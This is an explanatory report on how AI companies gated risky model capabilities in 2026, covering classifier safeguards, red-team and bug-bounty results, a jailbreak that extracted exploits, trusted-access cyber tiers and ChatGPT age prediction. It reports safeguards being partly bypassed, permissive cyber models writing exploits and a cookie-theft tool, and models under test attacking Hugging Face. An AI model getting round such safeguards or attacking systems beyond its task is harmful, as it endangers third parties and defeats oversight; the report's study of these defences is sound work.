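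For biological weapons, the last two terms are little better than guesses, because attempts are rare, the possible harm is enormous, and even a randomized laboratory trial left it unclear how much AI helps a novice. The formula is more useful for finding the weakest safeguard than for producing a reliable total. It also covers only people who use the company's service. Anthropic thought that a determined, sophisticated and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of accessing Mythos 5's biological abilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing the weights, but did not believe that such states were making this a priority.

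### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

In April 2026, Anthropic hoped to eventually release abilities like those of Mythos Preview to all its users, once it had new safeguards that could "reliably prevent misuse". This condition limited residual risk but set no numerical threshold. When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, it had a set of measures and test scores to argue that it had met the condition.

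The main safeguard was a new set of classifiers covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training another model on Fable's answers). Anthropic included distillation because a rival could use it to build a similarly capable model and release that model without safeguards.

The cybersecurity safeguard works in two stages. A small program called a probe reads the model's internal activity during every conversation and flags suspicious ones. A separate language model then examines the flagged conversations and decides whether to block, taking the probe's verdict into account. The probe can run on all traffic because it uses little compute, and the language model, which uses more, runs only when needed.

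When a classifier blocks a request in Anthropic's apps, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user gets a notice. Customers who use the model through their own software get a refusal and the reason for it, unless they have set up the same fallback. In Anthropic's early data, fewer than 5 percent of sessions had a fallback.

Another classifier covered work on building frontier AI models. At first, users could not see when it was acting. After protests, Anthropic made this visible and told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff".

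Anthropic also began requiring 30-day retention of all traffic on models of this class, including traffic from business customers. It promised not to train on the data and to log every time an employee looked at it. Keeping these records improves the detection term in the formula, but it is a problem for companies with strict rules about confidential data.

The tests in the system card concentrated on cybersecurity:

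| Who attacked | What they attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per task, with restarts | Completed 5% of short tasks, against 57% on Opus 4.8 |
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak, two jailbreaks for single tasks |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
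| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5's final safeguards | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single requests, then some multi-step attacks, but no reliable completion of long tasks |
| Trajectory Labs, a testing firm | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days to adapt an earlier method | One working browser attack and some simpler tasks, no universal jailbreak |

Anthropic's launch post highlighted the bug bounty, which produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds. Nearly all of the attempts were on Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, and 100,000 attempts in 1,000 hours averages one every 36 seconds, so most were probably quick tries. As Anthropic acknowledged, participants also could not automate their attacks through the programming interface or rewind a conversation after a block. Anthropic's automated attacker could rewind,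 which makes the drop from 57 to 5 percent more informative, although many of the tasks were simple.

Whether the safeguards survived several days of expert attack depends on what counts as breaking them. The UK institute got a harmful answer within hours, but could not reliably complete a long attack in the roughly two days it had. It was still working on a modification that might succeed. The institute warned that these results were interim and that the time it took did not measure how Fable 5 compared with other models. Anthropic was mainly concerned with long attacks, because they make widespread abuse possible, so it is reasonable to count only reliable long attacks as breaking the safeguards. That standard would be more convincing if Anthropic had specified it before the test.

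Anthropic set a higher bar than its compliance framework required. It put Mythos 5 in the lower of two risk tiers for cyberattacks because the model could not run whole operations with new methods by itself, and it added the extra safeguards by choice. Dianne Penn, a product head at Anthropic, attributed the timing of the release to greater confidence in the safeguards. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, pointed out that the release came just over a week after the company confidentially filed to go public. The test results support Penn's explanation, but they can't show how long Anthropic would have waited if it had not been planning to go public.

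Amazon researchers found a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to provide an exploit. Their report led the US government to impose export controls in June. Anthropic said the technique had exposed no ability unique to Mythos-class models, and it relaunched Fable 5 on 1 July with a new classifier. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the classifier blocked the technique in over 99 percent of cases. Persistent attackers can do a lot with the remaining cases, as the worked example shows, though Anthropic said the answers that slipped through would not be detailed enough to help them. The figure also applies only to this known technique.

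That episode showed that there was no agreed way to describe how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic and partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google began drafting a scale, which SecurityBrief UK describes as running from CJS-0 to CJS-4. It rates jailbreaks partly by how much ability they unlock and how broadly. With this scale, a company could promise to withdraw a model if anyone found a jailbreak above a given level, which is far more definite than promising robust safeguards.

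### The price of strictness

Anthropic tuned the classifiers to block too much rather than too little. Fallbacks occurred in under 5 percent of sessions on average, but some users saw far more of them than others. Someone drafting contracts might never see one, while a biologist would see them constantly. In the first days, the question "What is protein?" triggered one, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Security researchers had the same trouble. In SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public*, Valentina Palmiotti of IBM complained that the model rejected anything "tangentially cyber related", even reading a blog post.

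*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, because a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Such a classifier is hard to build because so much of biology is dual use. For example, making a live vaccine involves growing the germ it protects against, and scientists developed the blood pressure drug captopril from toxic components of snake venom.

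On 7 August Anthropic replaced the classifier with one that sent about 85 percent fewer biology requests to a weaker model in the company's tests. To build it, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what to block, consulted experts and retrained the classifier on new examples. Most ordinary questions about symptoms, laboratory results and schoolwork now reach Fable 5. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, so Fable 5 remains unusable for professional drug development.

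The 85 percent figure also means that, by Anthropic's own later standard, roughly six in seven of the launch version's biology fallbacks were unnecessary. But the alternative in June was to withhold the whole model, which would have left biologists using Opus 4.8 for everything. Compared with a delay, the crude safeguard took nothing away from biologists and gave everyone else a better model two months earlier. That is a good argument for accepting the safeguard for a while, but it gets weaker the longer the broad block lasts, because the block must then be compared with the narrower safeguard the company could have built in the meantime.

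The crude safeguard may still have met April's condition. Anthropic found that Fable 5 performs almost identically to Opus 4.8 on cyberattack tasks because the classifiers fire so consistently. On that evidence, the June release gave the public the model's coding, analysis and capacity for long tasks, but not the hacking ability that had made Anthropic hold back Mythos Preview. Under the one-line rule, the release met the bar largely by limiting which behaviour was released.

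Releasing a model with a classifier that blocks attackers and defenders alike is legitimate, and arguably the most responsible option when nobody can build a precise safeguard. But because the classifier doesn't have to tell the two groups apart, this approach postpones the hardest question of how reliably a safeguard must do so when both make the same request. To serve defenders, Anthropic vets them and gives them access to Mythos.

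A broad safeguard is not necessarily a strong one. Blocking a whole subject makes an attacker work harder to disguise a request, but the UK institute still got past the safeguard in a few hours, while harmless users were complaining about blocked blog posts. Such complaints are evidence of how broadly the classifier blocks requests, but only attacks on it can show how hard it is to evade.

### Where the bar stands with Fable 5.2

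Each time a company narrows a broad safeguard, it releases a little more of the withheld behaviour, which again raises the question of how good the safeguard must be. For the August change, Anthropic reported checking that the new classifier still generally flagged harmful and dual-use research. It did not say in the announcement how long the classifier had withstood attacks by experts.

Fable 5.1 became generally available at the start of September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Every user could now have the model look for vulnerabilities in source code, a use that defenders had particularly missed. But because the model was better at cyberattacks than Fable 5, Anthropic also chose a wider safety margin, the band of probably harmless requests that a classifier blocks as a precaution. False positives were still rarer than at Fable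 5's launch. Anthropic reported no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak, which is a different test from the absence of a universal jailbreak, so the results for the two models are not directly comparable.

Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November with the same basic arrangement. Anthropic says in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards allow it to offer the model to everyone.

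Anthropic judged that the new model, like Mythos 5, fell short of its threshold for novel biological weapons. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agreed, but he doubted that Anthropic's method would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance, and he asked what score would have led to the opposite conclusion. The same question applies to the safeguards. "Strong", like "reliably prevent misuse" in April, limits residual risk without giving a number, so Anthropic could keep using the word while the model's abilities grew faster than its protections.

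## Giving risky capabilities only to vetted users

A classifier evaluates a request without information about who sent it. An engineer checking that a patch works and a criminal planning to break into unpatched servers may both ask for a working attack on the same published flaw, and the classifier has to treat them alike. Trusted access, which means giving vetted users a version of a model with some safeguards removed, lets the company help the engineer. In the one-line rule, the group G becomes the vetted users, and the safeguard S is what the company knows about them, including their identity, their work, how well they protect their accounts, and how they use the model.

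### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot in February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), individuals who passed an automated identity check faced fewer obstacles when using the models for security work, and a limited number of organisations could get more permissive models. Willison (2026) described the check for individuals as a photo of a government ID, processed by the company Persona. This ties an account to a real person, which makes a ban harder to evade, but it doesn't establish that the person works in security or has permission to test anything.

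On 14 April, a week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI said it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse less and to analyse compiled programs without their source code. SecureWorld's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.4-Cyber, Expands Trusted Access Program* (2026) reported that individuals could verify themselves on a web page, while companies applied through an account representative. Only users in the highest tiers got the new model. OpenAI warned that it might restrict customers whose use it could not see, such as those whose data it does not retain. A company that keeps no records of use cannot check what customers do after it vets them, so it has to rely on the vetting alone.

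In May OpenAI offered three levels of access to its next model, GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates them with a flaw in React Server Components, a web technology, that had been public since December 2025. When a user asked for a working exploit, the default GPT-5.5 refused and offered a tool that checks for vulnerable versions. With trusted access, the same model wrote the exploit and a vulnerable dummy server to test it on. It declined when the user asked it to run the attack on a live web address, but GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive version, built a tool to do so.

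That last request doesn't show who owns the address. OpenAI had verified the user more strictly and restricted the approved uses, but the model had no way to distinguish an authorised test from a break-in. At the middle level, safeguards still blocked credential theft, malware deployment, attacks on other people's systems, and techniques for staying hidden in a system after a break-in.

In August OpenAI reorganised the programme into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue removes the screening around the general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the refusals trained into the model. Red adds GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less and to be better at some attack techniques. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares the tiers on an internal set of advanced requests, such as chaining exploits together or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed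 1.5 percent of these for an ordinary user and 2.0 percent for a Blue user, whereas GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0 percent. Blue is useful for everyday defensive work but adds almost nothing for the most dangerous requests, so vetting matters mainly for access to Red.

In one of OpenAI's examples, the request is for a Mac tool that bypasses the prompts of the built-in password store and decrypts Chrome's cookies. GPT-5.6-Cyber complied, while its predecessor refused. Stolen cookies can let a thief into someone's accounts without a password, so this comes close to the credential theft that OpenAI had said in May its safeguards would block. Within three months, OpenAI had changed what it would block, at least for the top tier.

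OpenAI rated GPT-5.6-Cyber High in cybersecurity, one level below Astra (Axios, *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*, 2026). Forlini's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (2026) reports that the few testers with Astra's full cyber abilities included the US government and companies in the trusted access programme, whose names OpenAI declined to give. In November, OpenAI introduced *GPT‑6 Cyber*, a specialised model trained to stay within the scope that the researcher sets. This partly addresses the problem of the unknown web address, since the user has to state the limits of the test, but a dishonest user can state false ones.

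OpenAI now requires individual applicants to the programme to be adults on a paid plan, pass an identity check and use a physical security key, so that a stolen password is not enough to get in. The reduced refusals are off by default, even for approved users, and companies can limit them to chosen staff and projects. Even Red keeps some safeguards. Users may not resell their access, build it into a product for customers, or test a system without the owner's permission.

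### Anthropic's route from invitation to application

Anthropic at first picked its trusted users itself. When it added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing in June 2026, it chose them mainly for the damage that an attack on their software could do. For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new members came from more than 15 countries and included suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Choosing users by importance produces a small group of well-known organisations that are easy to vet. But Anthropic also thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools, and it could not hand-pick that many.

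It then widened access in two ways. In August it began offering the results of the model's work without direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the risk is highest when users can steer the model directly. Customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product, can have Mythos 5 search their own code and receive a list of flaws with suggested fixes, but they cannot ask the model for an exploit. In terms of the one-line rule, this narrows the behaviour B so that the group G can grow.

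The other way to get access is to apply. In October, Anthropic announced three tiers to replace a single level that had covered only its less capable models (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). Under the current rules, every tier includes Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic, *Cyber Verification Program*). The table compares these rules with OpenAI's. Penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses.

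| Tier, late 2026 | Who can apply | What it unlocks | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals for defensive work on some models, but not on Astra or the GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 models | Identity, intended use, a physical security key for individuals |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals on the newest models, plus GPT-5.6-Cyber, for penetration testing and exploit development | Separate approval and stronger verification |
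| OpenAI, GPT-6 Cyber | Red organisations approved for this model | The newest specialised model | A verified security setup, including a list of permitted internet addresses |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether suspected flaws are real | Identity or business registration, a description of the work, multi-factor login |
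| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Penetration testing and exploit development | Proof of a testing record, background checks, company-controlled devices |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Attack tests on critical systems, such as power grids | In-depth review together with the US government |

Anthropic bans some activities in every tier, including extortion, election interference, denial-of-service attacks and mass data destruction. It also requires data retention for nearly everyone in the programme so it can look for misuse. Some of the evidence it uses can be checked independently, such as a public credit for finding a flaw. Anthropic asks applicants to attest that they meet other requirements, including background checks and device security.

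Organisations in biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2 as well, according to Anthropic's launch announcement. Google went further with Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model at the time. On 30 September, AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Google would withhold it from the public "for now" and give it only to selected users. Anthropic offered everyone else Fable and OpenAI offered them a restricted Astra, so the public lost only some of each model's abilities.

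### The head-start argument

The usual justification for trusted access in cybersecurity is that it gives defenders a head start. Anthropic wrote in August that Glasswing had given them time to find and fix flaws before similar models became generally available or reached malicious actors. The argument needs four premises:

1. Early access helps defenders more than it helps attackers.
2. Vetting keeps out nearly everyone who would use the model to attack.
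3. Defenders use the time to fix flaws.
4. Attackers do not get equally good tools elsewhere before the fixes are in place.

The case for the first premise is that fixing a flaw closes it to every attacker at once. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two unknown flaws in Chrome's V8 engine and reported them to Google, which issued a fix. The fix protects everyone who installs it. Until they do, more people know about the flaw because of the discovery, and a published patch can show attackers where to look. Defenders also have to fix every serious flaw, because an attacker needs only one. So the premise is plausible for software whose makers fix flaws and distribute updates quickly, but much weaker for a water plant that runs the same software for twenty years.

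Withholding the ability from everyone also hurts defenders. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Forlini recounts that Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models to deal with the attack, but they refused, so it turned to an open Chinese model. The episode is a good argument for trusted access over blanket refusals. It also shows that defenders need approval before an emergency, since Anthropic's two-day target for deciding on Defense Access, though quick for vetting, is slow for a company with an intruder in its network.

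### Whether vetting keeps attackers out

Vetting can fail if an attacker poses as a defender, an honest firm employs a dishonest tester, or a thief takes over an approved account. Identity checks mostly help against impostors, and security keys mostly help against account theft. Neither does much about a dishonest tester, who has a real name, a real job and a legitimate login. The companies rely on monitoring, background checks and limits on the number of users to address that risk.

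OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry additional risks "whether from misuse or misalignment". Misalignment means that the model does something its user did not want, such as attacking a system outside the test. Vetting users does not protect against that, so OpenAI also recommends running the models in isolated environments and requiring risky actions to pass review first.

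Even good vetting lets more attackers through as a programme grows. Roughly:

*bad accounts left = approved accounts × (share misused + share stolen) × share that monitoring misses*

The following rates are invented. Each year, one in 1,000 approved users misuses the model, thieves take over another four in 1,000 accounts, and monitoring stops 80 percent of these cases before serious harm.

| Approved accounts (all figures invented) | Misused by their owners | Stolen | Left after monitoring |
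|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 400 | 100 |
| 100,000, with security keys that prevent nine thefts in ten | 100 | 40 | 28 |

With 1,000 accounts, the company can expect one bad account a year to slip through, and with 100,000 it can expect 100, even if it vets each applicant just as well. Security keys reduce the 100 to 28, and most of those are owners misusing their own accounts, which keys can't prevent. To get back down to one, monitoring would have to catch more than 99 percent of cases. The real rates may also get worse as a programme grows, because its first members tend to be organisations the company already knows.

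Whether 28 is too many depends on what one account can do. If each could cause only limited damage, the benefit to 100,000 defenders might easily outweigh the harm, since the benefit also grows with the programme. If a single account could help bring down a power grid, the total number of such accounts matters more than the rate. This difference in potential harm is the best reason for having tiers. Anthropic sets no default limit on users for ordinary defensive work but allows each organisation only 25 users for attack tests on critical systems.

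### What defenders have done with the time

By June, Glasswing's partners had reported more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and by October Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026) put the total at more than 100,000 vulnerabilities of all kinds. But finding flaws makes people safer only once someone fixes them, and Anthropic (2026) conceded that month that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

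The harshest public assessment is *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security firm VulnCheck. The firm had identified 442 entries in the public catalogue of software flaws that credit Anthropic, about 0.5 percent of the year's total, and attackers had exploited two of them. Anthropic itself had counted 37,966 findings as of 2 November. Its public ledger of flaws in open-source software listed 7,349 of them and marked only 217 as fixed. In the previous two months, the total number of findings had grown by nearly 12,000 and the number of fixes by only 15.

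Part of this criticism compares the number of fixes with the wrong total. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026), the 37,966 are candidates the model produced. Outside reviewers had looked at 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2 percent. Maintainers cannot fix flaws that nobody has reported, so the fixes are better compared with the 5,087 findings that Anthropic had disclosed. At the end of November, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gave a newer count of 629 confirmed patches for those 5,087, about one in eight. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that these counts also leave out flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find in their own products and quietly repair. Those repairs could be the larger part of the benefit, but outsiders cannot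 measure them.

VulnCheck is also too quick to treat the two exploited flaws as proof that the danger was exaggerated. So few exploited flaws could equally mean that defenders succeeded in repairing flaws before attackers found them, or that the flaws were never of much use to attackers.

VulnCheck is right about the backlog, though. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that the limit is the number of people available to validate what the model finds. Between 26 August and 2 November, the number of reviewed candidates on the dashboard rose from 5,008 to 6,376, or about 20 a day. At that pace, reviewing the remaining 31,590 would take more than four years, even if the model found nothing new. Over roughly the same period, the model found more than eight times as many candidates as people reviewed.

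Anthropic's answer is OSS Scanner, a free service that regularly scans open-source projects that request it. VulnCheck objects that this shifts validation to the maintainers. It cites the program curl, whose maintainers had rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as minor, and not yet assessed the other nine. One project is a small sample, but its record is far worse than the 94.2 percent for reviewed candidates, which suggests that this figure should not be assumed for reports that skip the review.

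So the third premise holds only in part. Defenders used the head start to search for flaws, and the large companies among them probably also used it to fix them, but most of the flaws reported in open-source software still had no confirmed patch after nearly eight months. Anthropic plans to introduce a 30-day disclosure period for high- and critical-severity flaws in January 2027. A disclosure period is normally the time a maintainer has before the finder goes public, so this may speed up repairs, but it also puts more pressure on volunteers who are already behind.

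### How long the head start lasts

In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have Mythos-class models within six to 12 months, and thought those companies might release them without safeguards. OpenAI had Astra by September, but restricted its cyber abilities. The head start effectively ends when unvetted users can get a comparable model.

That would most likely happen through an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer publishes. The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones. How much that lag matters depends on the speed of progress, which has been very fast. According to Anthropic, language models' scores on CyberGym, an academic test of finding flaws, rose from under 20 percent at the start of 2025 to over 85 percent in 2026. Open-weight models may therefore be much weaker today and still match today's best closed models before maintainers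 have worked through their current backlog.

Other people are already finding some of the same flaws. VulnCheck counted two duplicates in Anthropic's ledger in September and 1,670 in November, and argues that the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to get there first. Part of the jump may come from Anthropic updating the ledger in large, infrequent batches, and the other finders may also have had trusted access. But if honest researchers can find these flaws independently, attackers probably can too.

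Attackers also don't need equally capable tools to do damage. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The centre found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind. It thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

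This evidence is mixed. If attackers were still using familiar methods, they had probably not caught up with Mythos, and the head start was intact. But the victims of these attacks would have gained more from installing existing updates than from the discovery of new flaws. The resold access also shows that people will pay to get round a company's control over who uses its models, and they would presumably pay more for an account with reduced safeguards than for an ordinary one.

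The fourth premise was therefore probably still true in late 2026, but it will stop being true at a time that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI controls. A head start of a year or so justifies the gate only if the repairs can be made in that time, so money for patching matters at least as much as better vetting. In August, Anthropic announced a fund of $35 million in model credits for open-source security to help with this. But credits pay for computing, and judging by the ledger, the shortage seems to be of people.

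The argument does not carry over to biology in the same form. A software flaw can be patched for everyone with one update, but a vaccine against a new virus takes much longer to develop and distribute. The main reason to give biomedical researchers a less restricted model is the value of their research, which the classifiers on the public models would otherwise block. That value remains after rivals catch up, so in one way the case is stronger than the one for cybersecurity. But it depends almost entirely on vetting, because one mistaken approval could contribute to a catastrophe that honest researchers could not undo.

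### Who gets left out

Critics can object that a vetted programme protects those who are already well protected. A large bank has certificates, auditors and an account manager at the AI company, while a two-person security firm, an independent researcher or a hospital abroad may have none of these and face the same attackers. If vetted firms find flaws faster, smaller competitors also lose business to them, and the AI company influences who can make a living in security. Forlini reports that OpenAI regards sales for cyber defence as a critical source of revenue, which gives it a commercial stake in these decisions.

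The companies have several replies. Anthropic accepts individuals for Defense Access, including bug hunters and volunteer maintainers. It also has a separate route to Red Team Access for smaller testing firms that lack formal accreditation. Such a firm needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and either a recent client reference or a recent redacted report. A small established firm could meet these requirements, but a new one could not. A firm that is turned down can reapply after seven days and keeps any lower tier it qualifies for. OpenAI says that buying its products does not guarantee access.

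Both companies also reach smaller organisations through intermediaries. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes an arrangement in which approved security firms use the models on behalf of their customers, who never get direct access. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, announced in September, commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for essential services in the US and abroad. For a hospital without a security team, working through a security firm is probably better than direct access, because the hospital needs someone to fix its systems more than it needs a model.

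Vetting is more awkward for foreign defenders. Glasswing has members in more than 15 countries, so Anthropic does not exclude them for being foreign. But Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government. People who test a European or Indian power grid would therefore have to describe the sensitive work they want to do in a process that involves another country's government. Some governments will not want that, even if they trust Anthropic.

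None of the intermediaries helps independent researchers much, because these researchers pursue their own ideas about where a flaw might be. Anthropic's Defense Access gives them Mythos 5.2, but exploit development is limited to a tier for organisations. OpenAI offers them less: Blue users get the standard safeguards on Astra, GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2, and individuals cannot apply for Red, although a few have it as an exception. In April OpenAI had written that it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", which is hard to reconcile with barring individuals from applying whatever their record.

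## Age checks as the condition for adult content in ChatGPT

OpenAI planned a safety gate for sexual content in ChatGPT, with an age check as the safeguard. Security testers who want a less restricted model have to show who they are and what work they do. For sexual content, OpenAI only needed to know whether each user was 18 or older, but it had to check this for an enormous number of people. The age check has been running since January 2026, but OpenAI has never released the sexual content.

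### From a December launch to no launch date

In September 2025, OpenAI's chief executive wrote in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* that adults should be able to use ChatGPT as they wish within very broad limits, including for flirtatious talk if they ask for it, while teenagers should get stricter rules (Altman, 2025). In October he announced that ChatGPT would soon offer "erotica for verified adults", as O'Brien (2025) reported in *Dating chatbot expert*. The start date was December, according to NYU Stern's *AI Chatbots' Coming Age-Verification Headache*.

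In December the date moved to the first quarter of 2026. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that the company wanted to get better at predicting age before the launch. *ChatGPT's 'adult mode' is expected to debut in Q1 2026* reports that OpenAI was testing in several countries whether its system could identify teenagers "and not mis-identify adults". TechRadar's *ChatGPT's adult mode is coming* reports that the mode would not launch until the age-prediction model proved effective. In the one-line rule, the behaviour B was sexually explicit conversation, the group G was adults, and the safeguard S was the age check. OpenAI never gave a figure for the bar R.

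OpenAI began rolling out age prediction on its consumer plans on 20 January 2026, but in early March it dropped its plan to release adult mode in the first quarter. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays 'Adult Mode' for ChatGPT* quotes a spokesperson who cited work of "higher priority for more users" and said that getting the experience right would take more time. The Star's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026) reports that the company put the plan on hold indefinitely on 26 March. It wanted long-term research into the effects of sexually explicit conversations and emotional attachment before deciding on a product.

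The hold still appears to be in place in December 2026. In September, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that ChatGPT still refused explicit requests and that the feature had no launch date, though OpenAI had not cancelled it. OpenAI's current help pages present age verification as a way to remove teen protections or to comply with the law in places such as Italy, not as a way to unlock erotica.

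The condition for releasing adult content changed from a working age check to research on the feature's effects, and OpenAI has so far not loosened its rules for adults as it had planned. Since August, it has used the age check to place people in ChatGPT for Teens, a stricter version for anyone who gives an age of 13 to 17 or whom the system estimates to be under 18. *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this version must not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings.

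### How ChatGPT estimates a user's age

The system estimates a user's age from signals in their account. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* lists the general topics a person talks about, the times of day they are active, how they use the account and how long it has existed. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) adds the user's stated age, which the system can overrule. No single signal proves a user's age, since a nurse on night shifts and a teenager on holiday may both be active at two in the morning. If the system is not confident or has too little information, it applies the under-18 rules. The estimate can change over time, so the system may move an adult's account to the teen version after months of normal use.

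That adult can correct the mistake through Persona, the company that also checks security users' identities. Persona asks for a live selfie, a government identity document or, in some countries, both. It deletes the images within seven days and passes on only a date of birth or an age estimate. OpenAI then stops running age prediction on the account. This spares adults from proving their age repeatedly, but a 16-year-old who gets through once, perhaps with an older brother's help, also avoids any further behavioural checks. A selfie without a document also gives only an estimate of age, which can be wrong.

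Adults wrongly placed in the teen version notice the restrictions and have a reason to complain, but teenagers classified as adults have no reason to report the mistake, so OpenAI has to find those errors itself.

### What the reported error rates measure

OpenAI's explanations of age prediction give no error rate. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* cites the best-known figure, from The Wall Street Journal, which reported that the system at one point misclassified minors as adults about 12 percent of the time. OpenAI told the Journal that its algorithm performed to industry standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof.

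The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) gives a rate of about 10 percent from internal testing and interprets it as one in ten users. That is a share of all users, whereas the Journal's 12 percent is a share of minors, and a system can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Neither article explains whose accounts OpenAI tested, how it knew the users' true ages, or how cautious the system's settings were. Both also omit the share of adults wrongly classed as minors, which is needed to tell whether 12 percent reflects a poor system or a lenient setting.

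Engadget reports that around 100 million teenagers use ChatGPT each week, so a 12 percent error rate would misclassify about 12 million of them. Fewer would probably have reached erotic chats, because many would never have asked for one and the system may have improved since the test. A separate identity check would have stopped others, but reports differ on whether OpenAI planned one. The Next Web writes that OpenAI relied on prediction rather than hard identity checks, while The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* mentions planned age verification for users 18 and older.

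The rule of treating doubtful cases as minors helps less than it seems to, because it catches only the teenagers the system is unsure about. If OpenAI was already applying the rule in that test, the 12 percent were teenagers the system confidently classified as adults.

### Accurate enough for whom

An age classifier typically gives each account a score, and the company chooses the score above which it treats the user as a minor. Lowering that cutoff catches more minors and also more adults. The two kinds of error are easy to work out:

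*minors who pass = accounts × share of minors × share of minors missed*

*adults blocked = accounts × share of adults × share of adults misjudged*

Suppose a service has a million accounts. At a lenient setting, its classifier misses 12 percent of minors, as in the Journal's report, and wrongly blocks 3 percent of adults. At a strict setting, it misses 2 percent of minors and wrongly blocks 15 percent of adults. All the figures except the 12 percent are invented.

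| Share of minors | Setting | Minors who pass as adults | Adults blocked | Accounts misjudged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Lenient | 12,000 | 27,000 | 3.9% |
| 10% | Strict | 2,000 | 135,000 | 13.7% |
| 30% | Lenient | 36,000 | 21,000 | 5.7% |
| 30% | Strict | 6,000 | 105,000 | 11.1% |

With one minor in ten accounts, the strict setting lets through a sixth as many minors but makes more than three times as many mistakes, because there are far more adults to misclassify. Of the 233,000 people it puts in the teen version, 135,000 are adults. Overall accuracy is a poor bar for this gate, because a system that classed every user as an adult would be right 90 percent of the time, compared with 86.3 percent for the strict setting, but would stop no minors.

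Moving from the lenient setting to the strict one keeps out 10,000 more minors but blocks 108,000 more adults, about 11 for each minor. If minors hold 30 percent of the accounts, the same classifier with the same settings blocks about three more adults for each additional minor it keeps out. A company that calls its age check accurate enough has accepted some ratio of blocked adults to excluded minors, whether or not it has calculated it.

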